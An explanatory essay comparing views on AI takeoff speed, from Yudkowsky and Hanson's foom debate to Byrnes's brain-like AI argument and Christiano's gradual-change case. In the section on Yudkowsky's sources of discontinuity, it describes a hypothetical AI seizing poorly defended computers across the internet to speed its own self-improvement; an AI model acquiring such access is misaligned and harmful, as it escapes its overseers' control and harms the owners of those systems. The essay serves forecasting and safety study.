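# Sudden or steady: two pictures of how AI could transform the world

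## Two pictures of an AI transition and the terms needed to compare them

In writing about artificial intelligence (AI), takeoff means the period in which AI goes from a modest influence on the world to the dominant one. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) notes that writers seldom say exactly what would count as a takeoff. People who expect one have disagreed about its shape for almost two decades, and most of the disagreement is between two pictures.

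In the sudden picture, the year before takeoff is fairly ordinary. AI systems write code, answer questions and fail at many things people find easy, and the world economy grows at its usual few per cent. Then one group of developers adds a component its system lacked, perhaps a way to keep learning from experience. Within days or months, the system is better at AI research than the people who built it, and it begins to improve itself. A year later, it is far ahead of every other system, though little in the charts from the year before takeoff pointed to this.

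In the steady picture, AI has already made the world unfamiliar by the year before takeoff. It does a large share of office work and research, several companies sell systems of nearly equal power, and governments have been arguing about them for some time. Over the next year, the world changes about as much as the observer would have predicted from the charts. Every powerful system has a slightly weaker predecessor that people have used, tested and criticized. If companies stopped buying computers and hiring researchers, AI progress would slow.

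The missing-gear view belongs to the sudden picture. It is the view that one further component will turn limited AI into AI that is far more powerful and improves itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, compared humans with chimpanzees in a 2008 blog post and thought the comparison hinted at "a machine that becomes far more powerful once the last gear is added". He called this only a light suggestion, because the two lineages separated long enough ago for evolution to have made many changes rather than one. *Missing gear for intelligence*, a wiki page on the argument, distinguishes the missing gear, which may be small, from a "secret sauce", which would be a large conceptual breakthrough. The page cites passages in Yudkowsky's writings that fit each idea.

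The steady picture can be compared to a dial that people turn to raise AI capability. On this steady-dial view, capability rises smoothly with effort, meaning the computing power, data, money and researchers' work that people put into AI progress.

A third position, the tipping-point view, borrows from both. It holds that capability rises smoothly throughout, but that at some level the rise begins to sustain itself. In the year before that point, an observer would see what the steady-dial view predicts. In the year after, the time between one system and the next would keep shrinking, and nobody could identify the component that caused the change.

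### Four questions inside "fast or slow"

Writers usually frame the disagreement as a choice between fast and slow takeoff, but this combines at least four questions: how large the biggest single step is, whether growth sustains itself, how long the whole change takes, and how visible it is to people outside the laboratories. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) makes similar distinctions and adds another question, whether one company or country ends up far ahead of the rest. It notes that a takeoff could be fast and still follow earlier trends, leave nobody far ahead, and not be driven by AI improving AI.

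The size of a step in progress is usually expressed in years. A discontinuity is a single step, on a stated measure, that equals many years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose the best score on a programming test has risen by 2 points a year, and one new system raises it by 30 points. That is fifteen years of progress in one step, so the system is a fifteen-year discontinuity on that test. If the same system also lowers the cost of finishing a software project by 5 per cent, and that cost was already falling by 5 per cent a year, the step in cost is worth one year and is not a discontinuity.

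So a claim that AI "will jump" is incomplete unless it specifies which measure will jump. Real jumps can be very large. Discover's *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise* equates the first nuclear weapons with about 6,000 years of earlier progress in the relative effectiveness of explosives. But a badly chosen measure can make a trivial change count as a jump. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* gives the example of the number of scooters of one brand, which presumably went from zero to one on the first day of production. By the arithmetic above, that is infinitely many years of progress in a day, and AI Impacts excludes such cases from its count.

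Whether growth sustains itself depends on a feedback loop, which here means AI improving AI, so that the output of each round is an input to the next. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of researchers, contains a plain wording of the idea: if AI systems do nearly all research and development, improvements in AI will speed up technological progress, including further progress in AI.

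A loop can exist but have little effect. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading group's notes on a chapter by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, gives the example of Google. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10 per cent faster to use. Its staff spend perhaps a couple of minutes a day searching the web, or 0.5 per cent of their working time, so the improvement saves 0.05 per cent of their time, and Google makes its next improvement 1.0005 times as fast as the last. If Google's products did nearly everything its staff needed, from driving them to work to organising their thoughts, a 10 per cent improvement in all of them might make the staff nearly 10 per cent more productive, and the loop would begin to have a noticeable effect. Bostrom uses the term "crossover" for the point at which a system's own work becomes the main source of its further improvement.

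Self-sustaining growth is growth that continues because of the feedback loop even if human effort stops rising. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses a stricter standard that requires AI progress to accelerate while computing power and human labour stay fixed. A system that kept improving at a constant rate under those conditions would meet the first definition but not Tadepalli's. People who argue about whether AI could "take off by itself" sometimes apply different standards to the same forecast.

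### Why a smooth change can still be a fast one

A change is continuous, as the term is used here, if each powerful system comes after a slightly weaker one, however short the time between them.

Suppose that each new system is 10 per cent better than the last on some measure, so that a hundredfold improvement takes 49 steps. Developers who have been producing one step a year would need 49 years to achieve this, but only 49 weeks if they sped up to one step a week. The steps are the same size in both cases, and none exceeds a single year of progress on the old trend, so there is no discontinuity, even though the faster series fits 49 years of progress at the old rate into less than one year.

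*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) presents a model in which this happens without anyone changing the pace by hand. The model tracks capability on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 stands for AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Total computing power doubles every six months, and better AI speeds up the research that produces the next AI. With the same computing power, research goes ten times as fast at the top of the scale as at the bottom. Capability reaches the halfway mark after about 15 months and covers the second half in about 3. The curve is continuous, but an observer who looked once a year would find capability below the halfway mark at the first look and off the top of the scale by the second. The tenfold speedup is an assumption, so the 15 and 3 months illustrate the shape of the curve and are weak evidence about actual dates.

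Other writers also argue that a continuous takeoff can be fast. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares takeoff to the face of Mount Everest, where the height changes only slightly from one millimetre to the next but the slope is still too steep to ski safely. Cotra and Piper argue in *Continuous doesn't mean slow* that a laboratory whose AI could fully replace its staff could multiply its workforce by 100,000, and that if those AIs did AI research, they could produce vastly superhuman systems in under a year. The timing would depend a good deal on whether so many copies could get enough computing power for their experiments.

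How long an AI transition takes is a separate question from what drives the growth, since growth can be fast even without a feedback loop in software. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers the decade after AI's total research effort matches that of humans. Its conservative scenario rules out both larger training runs and a software feedback loop, yet AI research effort still grows about fivefold a year, or roughly ten million times over the decade. With a loop, it grows 25-fold a year. These are scenario values and depend on how far present growth in computing power and efficiency continues.

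The distinction also appears in company planning. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) is Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most mental work. The plan rests partly on an assumption of "approximate continuity", which means that capability will not jump suddenly as computation, research effort and data increase gradually. The assumption does not specify how quickly those inputs will increase, and so how much could change in a given month.

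### What an outside observer would see

AI can improve gradually in the laboratory and still change the economy abruptly. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* divides the economy into a part that AI drives and a part that it does not. If the AI part begins at 1 per cent of the total and doubles every year, in the first year it adds 1 per cent to the economy's original size, which nobody would notice among the ordinary ups and downs. In the sixth year it adds 32 per cent. Although the AI part grows at a constant rate, people looking at the national accounts would see several quiet years followed by an upheaval.

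The change could take even longer to show up in physical technology. Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal* describes a classic fast takeoff in which AI automates AI research and becomes unfathomably superhuman within months. Batteries, robots and spacecraft hardly improve during those months, then advance by centuries' worth in months, weeks or days. A graph of AI capabilities would climb steeply and smoothly throughout, while a graph of physical technology, which is what most people experience, would stay almost flat and then rise sharply.

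Developers would be best placed to see rapid gains in AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted and human researchers checked, treats the degree to which AI is speeding up AI research as the indicator most relevant to such gains. Laboratories can track this directly, but outsiders would have to infer it from indirect signs, which the report describes as far less reliable.

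### Where the three views sit

Two of the four questions, the size of the biggest step and whether growth sustains itself, are enough to tell the views apart.

| | Growth depends on rising human effort | Growth sustains itself |
|---|---|---|
| **No large jump** | Steady-dial view: capability follows effort, and slows if effort levels off | Tipping-point view: capability rises smoothly, then begins to drive its own rise |
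| **Large jump** | A one-off jump that levels off | Missing-gear view: one component brings a leap in power, and self-improvement with it |

No camp defends the bottom-left cell, but it is a real possibility. The likeliest cause would be an overhang, an unused stock of computing power, data or knowledge that a new method could exploit at once. For example, a new training method might get ten times as much out of the computers already in data centres. Capability would leap as developers applied the method to machines they already owned. Once that stock was used up, further progress would again depend on building more computers and having more ideas. On a chart, capability would rise gently, then steeply, then gently again. A participant in the discussion of *Superintelligence 6* objected to treating overhangs as a reason to expect runaway growth, because they are one-off events and developers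 have probably used up most of them on the way to human-level AI. A leap might still be dangerous, since it could reach a level of capability for which nobody had prepared. It could also carry a system past the point where a feedback loop takes hold, in which case it would belong in the cell to the right.

The table also shows which evidence could decide between the views. The steady-dial and tipping-point views are the same up to the tipping point, so a smooth record so far is much stronger evidence against the missing-gear view than for either of the other two. In both the missing-gear and tipping-point views, growth eventually feeds itself, but the two differ on what happens before then.

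### What "slow" has come to mean

Most of the terms for how long a transition takes come from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom measured takeoff from human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence, meaning intelligence far beyond the human level. A fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries.

Later writers used "slow" for much shorter periods. In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano used it to mean that world output would double over a four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. In the view that Planned Obsolescence labels a "slow" takeoff, the world becomes unrecognisable within years of science being fully automated. Astral Codex Ten reports that Tom Davidson, modelling what some had called a slow takeoff, expected AI to take about three years to go from being able to do 20 per cent of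 human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. He expected significantly superhuman AI within a year after that. Bostrom would have called takeoffs of this length moderate.

*Slow takeoff is a terrible term for maybe even faster* argues that a "slow" takeoff, meaning a smooth one, could well finish earlier than a sudden one, because AI of middling ability would already be helping to develop its successors. In the sudden picture, AI contributes little to AI research until near the end. A commenter on that post adds that "slow" means more than ten years to one person and more than six months to another, and prefers to name a start and end point and give the time between them.

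## The case for a sudden change from one missing component

In late 2008, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated the likelihood of a sudden takeoff, known in slang as "foom", on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. A 2013 e-book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, collects the exchange. Yudkowsky's posts contain many of the reasons people still give for expecting a sudden takeoff.

### Where Yudkowsky expected jumps to come from

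Yudkowsky listed five sources of discontinuity: cascades, cycles, insight, recursion and "magic", by which he meant a smarter mind's ability to do things that less capable minds had thought impossible. About a week later he added sudden gains in resources. Magic mostly concerns what an AI could do once it was ahead, while the other sources are ways it might get ahead.

A cascade is a chain in which each improvement makes the next one more likely. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, Yudkowsky (2008) gave farming as an example. Farmers stayed in one place and traded the same goods again and again, so they began to record debts, and debt records led to writing. Farm surpluses also fed cities, where some people could spend their whole lives on one subject. He guessed that a similar chain separated humans from other apes. A cascade can happen even if people (or genes) keep trying things at the same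 rate, because they may reach a stretch where each success makes several more possible.

In a cycle, the same step repeats, and each output becomes the next input. His example was the first nuclear reactor, where adding slightly more of the same uranium turned a reaction that died out into one that grew.

Yudkowsky uses "insight" to mean a piece of knowledge that makes a whole range of problems easier to solve. The same few rules of calculus, for example, apply to planetary orbits, flowing water and cooling iron. He thought the ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins, was something like an insight in evolution, because it could make far more kinds of protein than it first did. But nobody can repeat Newton's step to get a calculus that is twice as powerful, so an insight brings one large gain rather than a repeating series of gains.

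Yudkowsky used the word "recursion" for the feedback loop of AI improving AI, which he compared to reinvesting the returns on a bond. If an investor spends the interest, total earnings after *t* years are *y* = *mt*, where *m* is the yearly return. If the investor reinvests it, growth is proportional to the amount already there, so d*y*/d*t* = *my*, and the total grows as *e* to the power *mt*. At 10 per cent a year, one unit becomes 6 units in fifty years if the interest is set aside and about 148 if it is reinvested continuously. Human researchers' brains stay the same as their AI improves, but when AI does the research, each improvement can also make the researcher better. Yudkowsky expected the real jump to come when an AI could do AI theory well enough to rewrite a standard AI textbook. He did not expect every feedback loop to produce rapidly accelerating growth, and in *Sustained Strong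 Recursion* he wrote that "most AIs won't hockey-stick". A compiler, the program that turns code into machine instructions, can optimise its own code, but that makes it somewhat faster and no better at optimising.

He illustrated a gain in resources by imagining an AI that runs on a thousand processors and would need fifty years to make the improvements it has already planned. The AI then takes over poorly defended computers across the internet, or rents more. Even if 10,000 times the computing power made it only ten times as fast, it would need five years instead of fifty, and each improvement along the way would shorten that time further. He also thought that computers had advanced much further than AI theory, so when someone found a correct theory, far more computing power would already be available than the AI needed.

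Of these, only insight requires a new component. A cascade needs a trigger, but that can be something ordinary, such as farming. Cycles and resource gains need only more of what developers already have, and recursion needs AI that is good enough at research, which ordinary improvement might supply. Someone could accept everything on the list except insight and arrive at the tipping-point view. The missing-gear view depends on whether a single idea could greatly advance AI, as calculus advanced physics. A reader of *Recursion, Magic*, another post in the series, asked Yudkowsky for evidence that insight applied to creating intelligence at all, arguing that recursion would not be powerful without it.

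### Three versions of the missing component

Yudkowsky's writings support both the idea that the missing component is a large discovery and the idea that it is a small last piece. In a passage collected in *Missing gear for intelligence*, he wrote that intelligence is mostly about architecture, and that architecture is mostly about deep insights.

Elsewhere in the collection he described a much smaller missing component. Removing a few simple gears that make up 2 per cent of a machine's mass, he wrote, can reduce its performance by far more than 2 per cent. His example was feral children, who grow up without the habits of thought that other children pick up from people around them. Those habits may be a shallow part of the mind's machinery, but children who lack them are much less capable. He also described a project that turns a seven-day lead over its nearest rival into an unbridgeable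 one. A rival that close presumably has nearly everything the leader has, so the last piece cannot be a huge breakthrough.

Yudkowsky himself pointed out that human evolution, the best-known example of a small last piece causing a sudden change, cannot literally have worked this way. Evolution keeps changes that help at once, so it cannot assemble a machine that does nothing until its last part is added. Engineers can build such a machine because they can make the parts in any order, even if those parts are useless until the machine is finished.

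A usefulness threshold could produce a sudden change without any special component. Suppose an AI with an IQ of 30 is no help with AI research, while one with an IQ of 35 can automate some part of it. The first project to reach 35 pulls away from the others, although the step from 30 to 35 was no bigger than the one before. Only the system's usefulness for building the next one would jump, while its measured capability would rise as steadily as before. The usefulness threshold is therefore easy to reconcile with a smooth record, but hard to distinguish from the tipping-point view.

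These versions imply different leaders. A large discovery could come from a small group that nobody was watching, and rivals might need years to understand it. If the missing piece is small, several laboratories are probably close to it, and luck may decide which gets there first. The programmer Wei Dai argued for a small missing piece by comparing people. He reasoned that the mathematician John von Neumann's brain must have had much the same architecture as a typical professor's, and could hardly have contained separate improvements to many parts. So a similar gain in AI might take only a few design changes, and a relatively small project could find them first. The comparison is good evidence that small changes to a working mind can matter a lot. But the typical professor's brain works very well without those changes, so the comparison gives little reason to think that an AI without them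 would be feeble.

The two sides have also misunderstood each other about what is supposed to jump. Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, explained in *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity* that he expected people to build AI in different ways, and some new designs to improve far more steeply than old ones from the moment they began to work. He did not mainly expect a single AI to leap forward in the middle of its training. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go by playing against itself, had no great jump in its learning curve, but its designers had rebuilt the architecture of the earlier program AlphaGo rather than just training it further. Katja Grace of AI Impacts replied that she too was usually thinking of one system doing much better than the system before it. The two sides still disagree about whether progress comes from existing designs getting better or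 from new designs that start on steeper curves.

### Byrnes's argument from the brain

Steven Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) makes the most detailed recent case for a large discovery. Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, thinks there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that nobody has found, and that AI built on it would go from obscurity to superintelligence within two years.

Byrnes begins with the human brain, which he treats as proof that such a core exists. The cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, consists of roughly 100 million repeating units, each with about six layers of cells. Byrnes thinks it is more or less one general learning method that starts out random and learns nearly everything it knows. Even if that is wrong about the cortex, the design of the whole brain has to fit in a fairly small genome. With that design unchanged, people invented farming, science,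 computers and rockets, none of which has much to do with survival on the African savannah. There are dozens of conflicting theories about what the cortex's layers do. If one of them were correct and complete, programmers could turn it into software that did what the cortex does. Nobody can, so Byrnes concludes that at least one very powerful learning method must still be undiscovered.

This addresses whether insight applies to intelligence, but leaves open how much insight is needed. In a comment on the post, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied that modern language models also have a simple core, which could be explained in a 30-page guide, and that they still took many years of research. Another reader, who had modelled parts of the brain below the cortex, thought the cortex and language models did roughly the same thing, and expected AGI to be "some extra stuff stapled to"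 a language model. On that reader's view, the missing component is smaller, and the large laboratories already have most of what AGI needs.

Byrnes argues that language models lack the core and get most of their ability by imitating human text. If reply X keeps following situation Y in the training data, the model learns to produce X in situation Y. A person who hears something she does not understand, by contrast, tries to work it out. Imitation gives a model a great deal of ability very quickly, but he thinks it is limited to what people already know. He contrasts this with the children who created Nicaraguan Sign Language among themselves after growing up with no grammatical language to copy. As a practical test, he suggests having an AI, with no human help, found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue, as some people have done. In mid-2025 he judged that AI was nowhere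 near passing this test, and he expected that language models never would.

Byrnes's claim about computing power is more extreme. He guesses that one gaming graphics card would be enough to run a human-level AI at human speed, and even to train it from scratch. He thinks training would take a thousandth of the computation used for the largest language models of 2022. OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, so Byrnes's training run would take about 2 × 10²². Greenblatt's rough figure for the computation in a human lifetime is fifteen times higher, at 3 × 10²³, and he estimated in 2025 that this much computing cost about $200,000. At that rate, Byrnes's training run would have cost something like $13,000. Byrnes bases his estimate on his opinions about which computations the brain performs, and he does not defend it in the post. If he is right, tens of thousands of groups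 around the world could train such a system, and nobody could find them by looking for large data centres.

The last step in the argument is Byrnes's estimate that it would take 0 to 30 person-years of research to get from a version that seems irrelevant to one that is superhuman in essentially every field. In *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario based on language models, the same progress takes millions of person-years.

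His main reason is that a method that does not imitate people has to work its way up to human understanding from nothing, as AlphaZero worked its way up to good play. Any obstacle that could keep it from becoming superhuman would probably also have kept it from using language or doing useful intellectual work, so the hard part would be over by the time anyone was impressed. Developers could then make it larger, run it faster, copy it and let the copies share what they learn. Neuroscientists have also written something like 100,000 papers on the details of the brain, and once developers understood the outline of how it works, these papers would help anyone who got stuck.

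He also challenges people who expect a gradual change to explain what would let the new method do impressive work but keep it from superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of effort. He cannot think of anything that would. In a note added in July 2026, he calls the popular account that language models have improved through a long series of small discoveries somewhat misleading. Where it is true, he thinks the gains come from language models' dependence on huge amounts of data and computing power, which a brain-like method would not share.

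None of this requires AI to improve itself. Byrnes expects that it could, but he thinks the important jump will already have happened by the time AI is that good at AI research. Yudkowsky, by contrast, treated AI doing AI research as central. Byrnes estimates that the discovery will come in "probably 5 to 25 years", but claims little confidence in the numbers.

### What Byrnes made of the coding agents

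By early 2026, AI agents could write and repair whole programs with little supervision. In an interview that February, Byrnes said he had not tried the newest ones himself but believed the reports. If forced to guess beforehand, he would have underestimated how capable language models would become. He also withdrew his earlier prediction that they would "plateau", since even chess programs keep getting better at chess. He now expects language models to keep improving but to remain weaker than people in certain respects.

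He did not think the agents undermined his main claim. The internet contains an enormous amount of code, and AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on specially made training material, much of it for programming. He guessed that if he spent a year inventing a strange programming language and kept it off the internet, he would still use it better than an AI agent could.

A larger thought experiment supports the same point. Human beings, with no outside source of new knowledge, invented language, science and the world economy. Byrnes doubts that millions of language models in a sealed data centre would do anything similar, even over thousands of years. A language model keeps what it knows in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and in its context window, the text it can consult while working. New ideas arrive in the context window, and he thinks it cannot hold a whole new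 field in which ideas build on one another for years. He doesn't expect retraining to fix this, because a model trained on its own conclusions would also absorb its mistakes and gradually get worse. A critic answered that people too build up knowledge over many lifetimes, with each generation teaching the next, and that a million copies of one model could likewise supply training material for its successor.

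Developers also train models by trial and error, rewarding them when they solve a math problem or write a program that works. This goes beyond imitation, but Byrnes thinks it adds little, because a long attempt at a problem is marked only right or wrong, while ordinary training on text gives feedback on every word. He mentioned research in which the original model could usually match the rewarded model's first answer within a thousand tries. On that evidence, the rewards contributed about ten bits of information, since 2¹⁰ is roughly a thousand. He added that research from outside the laboratories might not reflect their best methods.

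The weakness in this defence is its reliance on similarity. The interviewer objected that almost everything is made of parts that have appeared before, so after an AI succeeds at a task, a sceptic can always find some resemblance between the task and the training data. Byrnes's argument about a private programming language is better than his general remarks about novelty because someone could test it.

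### Many possible missing pieces

Yudkowsky and Soares make a less specific case in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The supplement accepts that AI progress looks incremental from some points of view, and cites the organisation METR's finding that the length of tasks AI systems can complete has grown roughly exponentially. But a quantity can rise smoothly and still cross a threshold beyond which the results are very different, as happens in a nuclear reactor. The supplement treats the gap between humans and chimpanzees as evidence that intelligence has at least one such threshold.

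Nobody knows which change carried our ancestors across the threshold, so nobody can judge how far current AI is from it. Perhaps a model three or four times larger would be enough. That would not take long, since by one unofficial estimate AI models grew about a thousandfold in four years, from GPT-2's 1.5 billion parameters to GPT-4's 1.8 trillion. Or perhaps AI needs a new architecture and a decade of science. AI may also lack things that never held humans back, such as long-term memory or the ability to keep learning, and something might "click" when developers supply them. Another candidate is the ability to build smarter AI. The supplement suggests that, for all anyone knows, a dozen factors could be the missing piece.

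Because there are several candidates, someone who is only slightly confident in each can still be fairly confident that one of them will matter. But the list mixes different kinds of change. A larger model just takes more effort, and AI building AI is a feedback loop, so both fit the tipping-point view at least as well as this one. Memory and continual learning are the real components, but even for these, the comparison with human ancestors shows at most that a threshold existed for those ancestors. *If Anyone Builds It* concedes that language or science might not act as a threshold for AI, which has had some knowledge of both from the start.

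The supplement also states that the book's main argument does not depend on any of this. Its authors think a fast takeoff is "decently likely", but expect disaster from superintelligence whether it arrives quickly or slowly.

### Would someone have found it already?

One objection, which Byrnes associates with Paul Christiano, is that if a method existed that gave far more powerful AI for far less money, someone would probably have found it already. Such a method would be worth a fortune, and companies and universities have been searching for decades, recently with billions of dollars.

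Byrnes concedes that such sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies with large profits at stake. His exceptions include wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin, a newly shaped baseball bat that spread in 2025 and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions. Most of these give his argument little support, because nobody had spent billions looking for, say, a better suitcase. Chain reactions are a better example, because they weren't possible until physicists understood the nucleus, and AI may likewise depend on something researchers don't yet understand. He also points to the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem that remains unsolved despite a million-dollar prize, though its proof may turn out to be short and elegant.

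The comparison with mathematics works only if half a solution is worth little, like half a proof. Otherwise companies would have found the first half, sold it and used the money to look for the rest. Byrnes thinks partial progress would go unrewarded. In the 2026 interview he compared language models to aeroplanes and brain-like AI to rockets. A heat shield is essential to a spacecraft, but it does not improve an aeroplane, so an airline would not pay for one.

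Greenblatt suggests the method might have remained hidden because experiments using as much computation as a human brain does in a lifetime have only recently become cheap. This explanation works for people who expect a new method to need that much computation, but not for Byrnes. By his figures, the money spent training GPT-4 in 2022 could have paid for a thousand complete runs of the new method. If he is right about the cost, only the difficulty of the idea can have stopped people from finding it.

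If the idea is that difficult, it may take a long time to find. One of Byrnes's readers observed that neuroscience is an old field that has not found the brain's core method, and saw no compelling reason to expect it within five or ten years. This is a reason to doubt that the discovery will come soon, but the change could still be sudden when it does.

### Would the first version be poor?

Greenblatt thinks a much stronger objection is that someone will have a worse version of the method before anyone has the complete one. The worse version will need far more computing power, and developers may combine it with language models, making it part of the existing trend. He expects that more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card, someone with a much bigger computing cluster will have trained a system that automates large parts of AI research.

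Byrnes agrees that brain-like AI will work badly before it works well, but he claims it will not look impressive until it is almost finished, so the bad period will pass while nobody is paying attention. He also doubts that anyone could add the useful parts to language models. He thinks the cortex is what matters, and that AI researchers already know and use most of the brain's other tricks. He doesn't think imitation would help the new method either. A surgical implant that made a person repeat whatever she heard others say in the same situation, for example, would interfere with her learning.

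Greenblatt answers that people do learn from one another, and that a brain-like system would probably perform better if it also trained on huge amounts of the best human work. Developers would have a strong incentive to try this because it would bring results sooner. He also disputes the lesson Byrnes takes from games. Computers took many years to pass through the human range in chess and Go, and programs that used human heuristics or imitated human games came fairly close to the best players. He estimates that even with AlphaZero's method, reaching a level far above any human took 30 to 300 times more computation than reaching the level of a skilled player.

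Another of Byrnes's readers disputed the claim about person-years directly. Evolution changes a little at a time and keeps what works, so the brain's method must consist of steps that each helped when they appeared. If there are twenty such steps, researchers might find a few, get an AI that is only as capable as an unskilled worker or is extremely expensive to run, and then spend years looking for the rest. That search would be the bottleneck that Byrnes cannot find. The same reader admitted that one of the twenty might matter more than all the others together. Someone else pointed out that engineers who copy a finished machine do not have to follow the order of its invention. Inventors improved the steam engine through a series of cruder engines that all ran, but someone copying a modern one piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place.

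This reply leaves open the possibility of a single missing component but does not make one likely. Engineers who wanted early results would build the parts in an order that made the unfinished machine useful, and investors would encourage them to. Byrnes's best defence is that language models have raised the standard for what counts as useful, so a half-finished rival would struggle to attract attention. That explains why the public might overlook the early versions, but not why completing them would take only 30 person-years.

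Greenblatt finds a large jump in AI progress fairly plausible. He gives about a 10 per cent chance of a jump worth at least two years of overall AI progress at some point before AI can fully automate AI research. He thinks a more extreme case is much less likely, and gives about a 3 per cent chance that a small team with fewer than 32 high-end AI chips, or the equivalent, goes from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, ahead of every larger project. The 3 per cent estimate assumes that the other projects are not deliberately holding back. Both numbers are his personal judgement.

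### What would count against the view

Greenblatt treats the huge investment AI has already attracted as evidence of about two to one in favour of a gradual change, because the gradual picture gave reason to expect such investment before superintelligence and the "brain in a box" picture did not. Evidence of that strength would hardly change the view of someone who had been very confident of a sudden change.

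Byrnes expects the jump to come from a different kind of system, so smooth progress in language models is weaker evidence against him than against someone who expects the missing piece to be added to them. Language models would provide strong evidence against him if they did things he thinks they cannot do, such as founding and running a billion-dollar company without help, or spending months building a new field of knowledge on their own earlier results. They would then either have the core of intelligence or not need it. His claim about the speed of the change would be wrong if a brain-like system did valuable work that language models could not do, but was still not superintelligent after hundreds of person-years of further research.

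The threshold argument is harder to refute, because its defenders can always name another missing component. But each component they name can be tested. If developers gave AI good long-term memory and the ability to keep learning, and it went on improving at the old rate, that would rule out two of the most plausible candidates.

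## The case for steady progress in proportion to effort

### Hanson's argument from tools

Robin Hanson began his side of the 2008 debate with an imaginary company called UberTool. It picks a set of tools that are useful for improving one another, spends millions improving them, and keeps the results to itself. When its costs have fallen far enough, it reveals itself and takes over most industries. Hanson asked readers what would convince them, as venture capitalists, that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. If nothing would, he asked, why should the same plan sound reasonable when the tools are AI programs?

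Tools have always helped people make better tools, and Hanson agreed that this contributes to growth. Occasionally a set of tools improves especially fast because each one greatly helps improve the others. He called these episodes storms and thought they usually ran out quickly. By his count, no more than three in human history were big enough to change the growth rate of the world economy.

The nearest thing to a real UberTool was the laboratory of Douglas Engelbart, a computing pioneer. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. Six years later he showed a thousand computer professionals the first mouse they had seen, along with hypertext, email and video conferencing. According to Hanson's account in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team broke up. The team had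 never become remarkably productive, even at improving its own tools. Hanson doubted that a demonstration of modern software would have helped them much, because a good tool needs thousands of small insights, which usually build up across a large community of people who make and use it.

If most progress is like this, every firm depends on things that other firms invented, and none can get far alone. A successful firm's suppliers share in its gains. Its rivals copy what they can learn of its methods, which is easier when everyone uses the same standards. Hanson included these among about fifteen factors that determine how far the best competitor gets ahead of the rest. Some others widen the gap. One is "lumpy" design, where quality depends on a few crucial choices, and a missing gear would be an extreme case.

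Yudkowsky accepted the whole list and added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own work. He thought this helped explain why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart's team had not. Hanson answered that he did not see why AIs should gain more from their earlier successes than human teams with good tools do. Engelbart's failure is good evidence that a partial feedback loop can stall, but it cannot settle the disagreement, because his tools helped with only part of the work and did not make their users smarter. Hanson's argument is also mostly about whether one project pulls ahead of the others, so even if he is right, the whole economy could still change quickly.

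### Christiano's "Takeoff Speeds"

Hanson expected the first human-level AIs to be copies of human brains running on computers, which looks less likely now than it did in 2008. In 2018, Paul Christiano's essay "Takeoff Speeds" made a case for gradual change that fits machine learning much better. Yudkowsky went through the essay section by section in September 2021 and then argued about it with Christiano in an online chat. The transcript, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), includes many of the essay's arguments and the replies to them.

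Christiano's basic argument is that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one, because slightly worse things are easier to build. The slightly worse AI would already transform the world, bringing almost as much economic growth and military power as the better one. So the world would have been through much of the change by the time the most powerful systems arrived. Christiano thought most technologies had followed this pattern, with nuclear weapons the biggest exception.

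Competition is Christiano's main reason for expecting AI to follow this pattern too. Once a lot of money enters a field, developers find the large, easy gains early and are left with a long series of small ones. He expected people to see powerful AI coming and to invest heavily. He reasoned that if it is worth raising a certain sum to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it was almost certainly worth raising half as much to train one that could transform the world and earn enormous profits in those six months.

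In the 2021 chat he said that individual AI projects would make sudden gains all the time, for example when a team learns of a technique that makes its system start working. But the best system in the world would rarely improve that way, because its builders would already be using the techniques that other people know about.

In the essay, Christiano also considers whether AI might suddenly become much more useful when it crosses a threshold of universality, meaning that with enough time it could learn to do anything. He answered that if universality is so valuable, designers will build it in early, even if that makes the AI slow or expensive. The first universal systems would then be poor at most things, so crossing the threshold would cause no upheaval. He suspected that developers could already have built such a system in 2018 but hadn't because it would have been too slow to be worth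 it.

Output could also leap if people slow AI down until it can do an entire job without them. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* explains why Christiano did not expect this in research. As AI improves, each breakthrough needs less human labour. If the last breakthroughs that involve people need only a thousandth of an hour of their time, removing that time changes very little. This reasoning assumes that an AI could do most of the research but not all of it. The post argues that such an AI could exist, since in some laboratories interns do much of the work and a brilliant professor solves the problems they can't.

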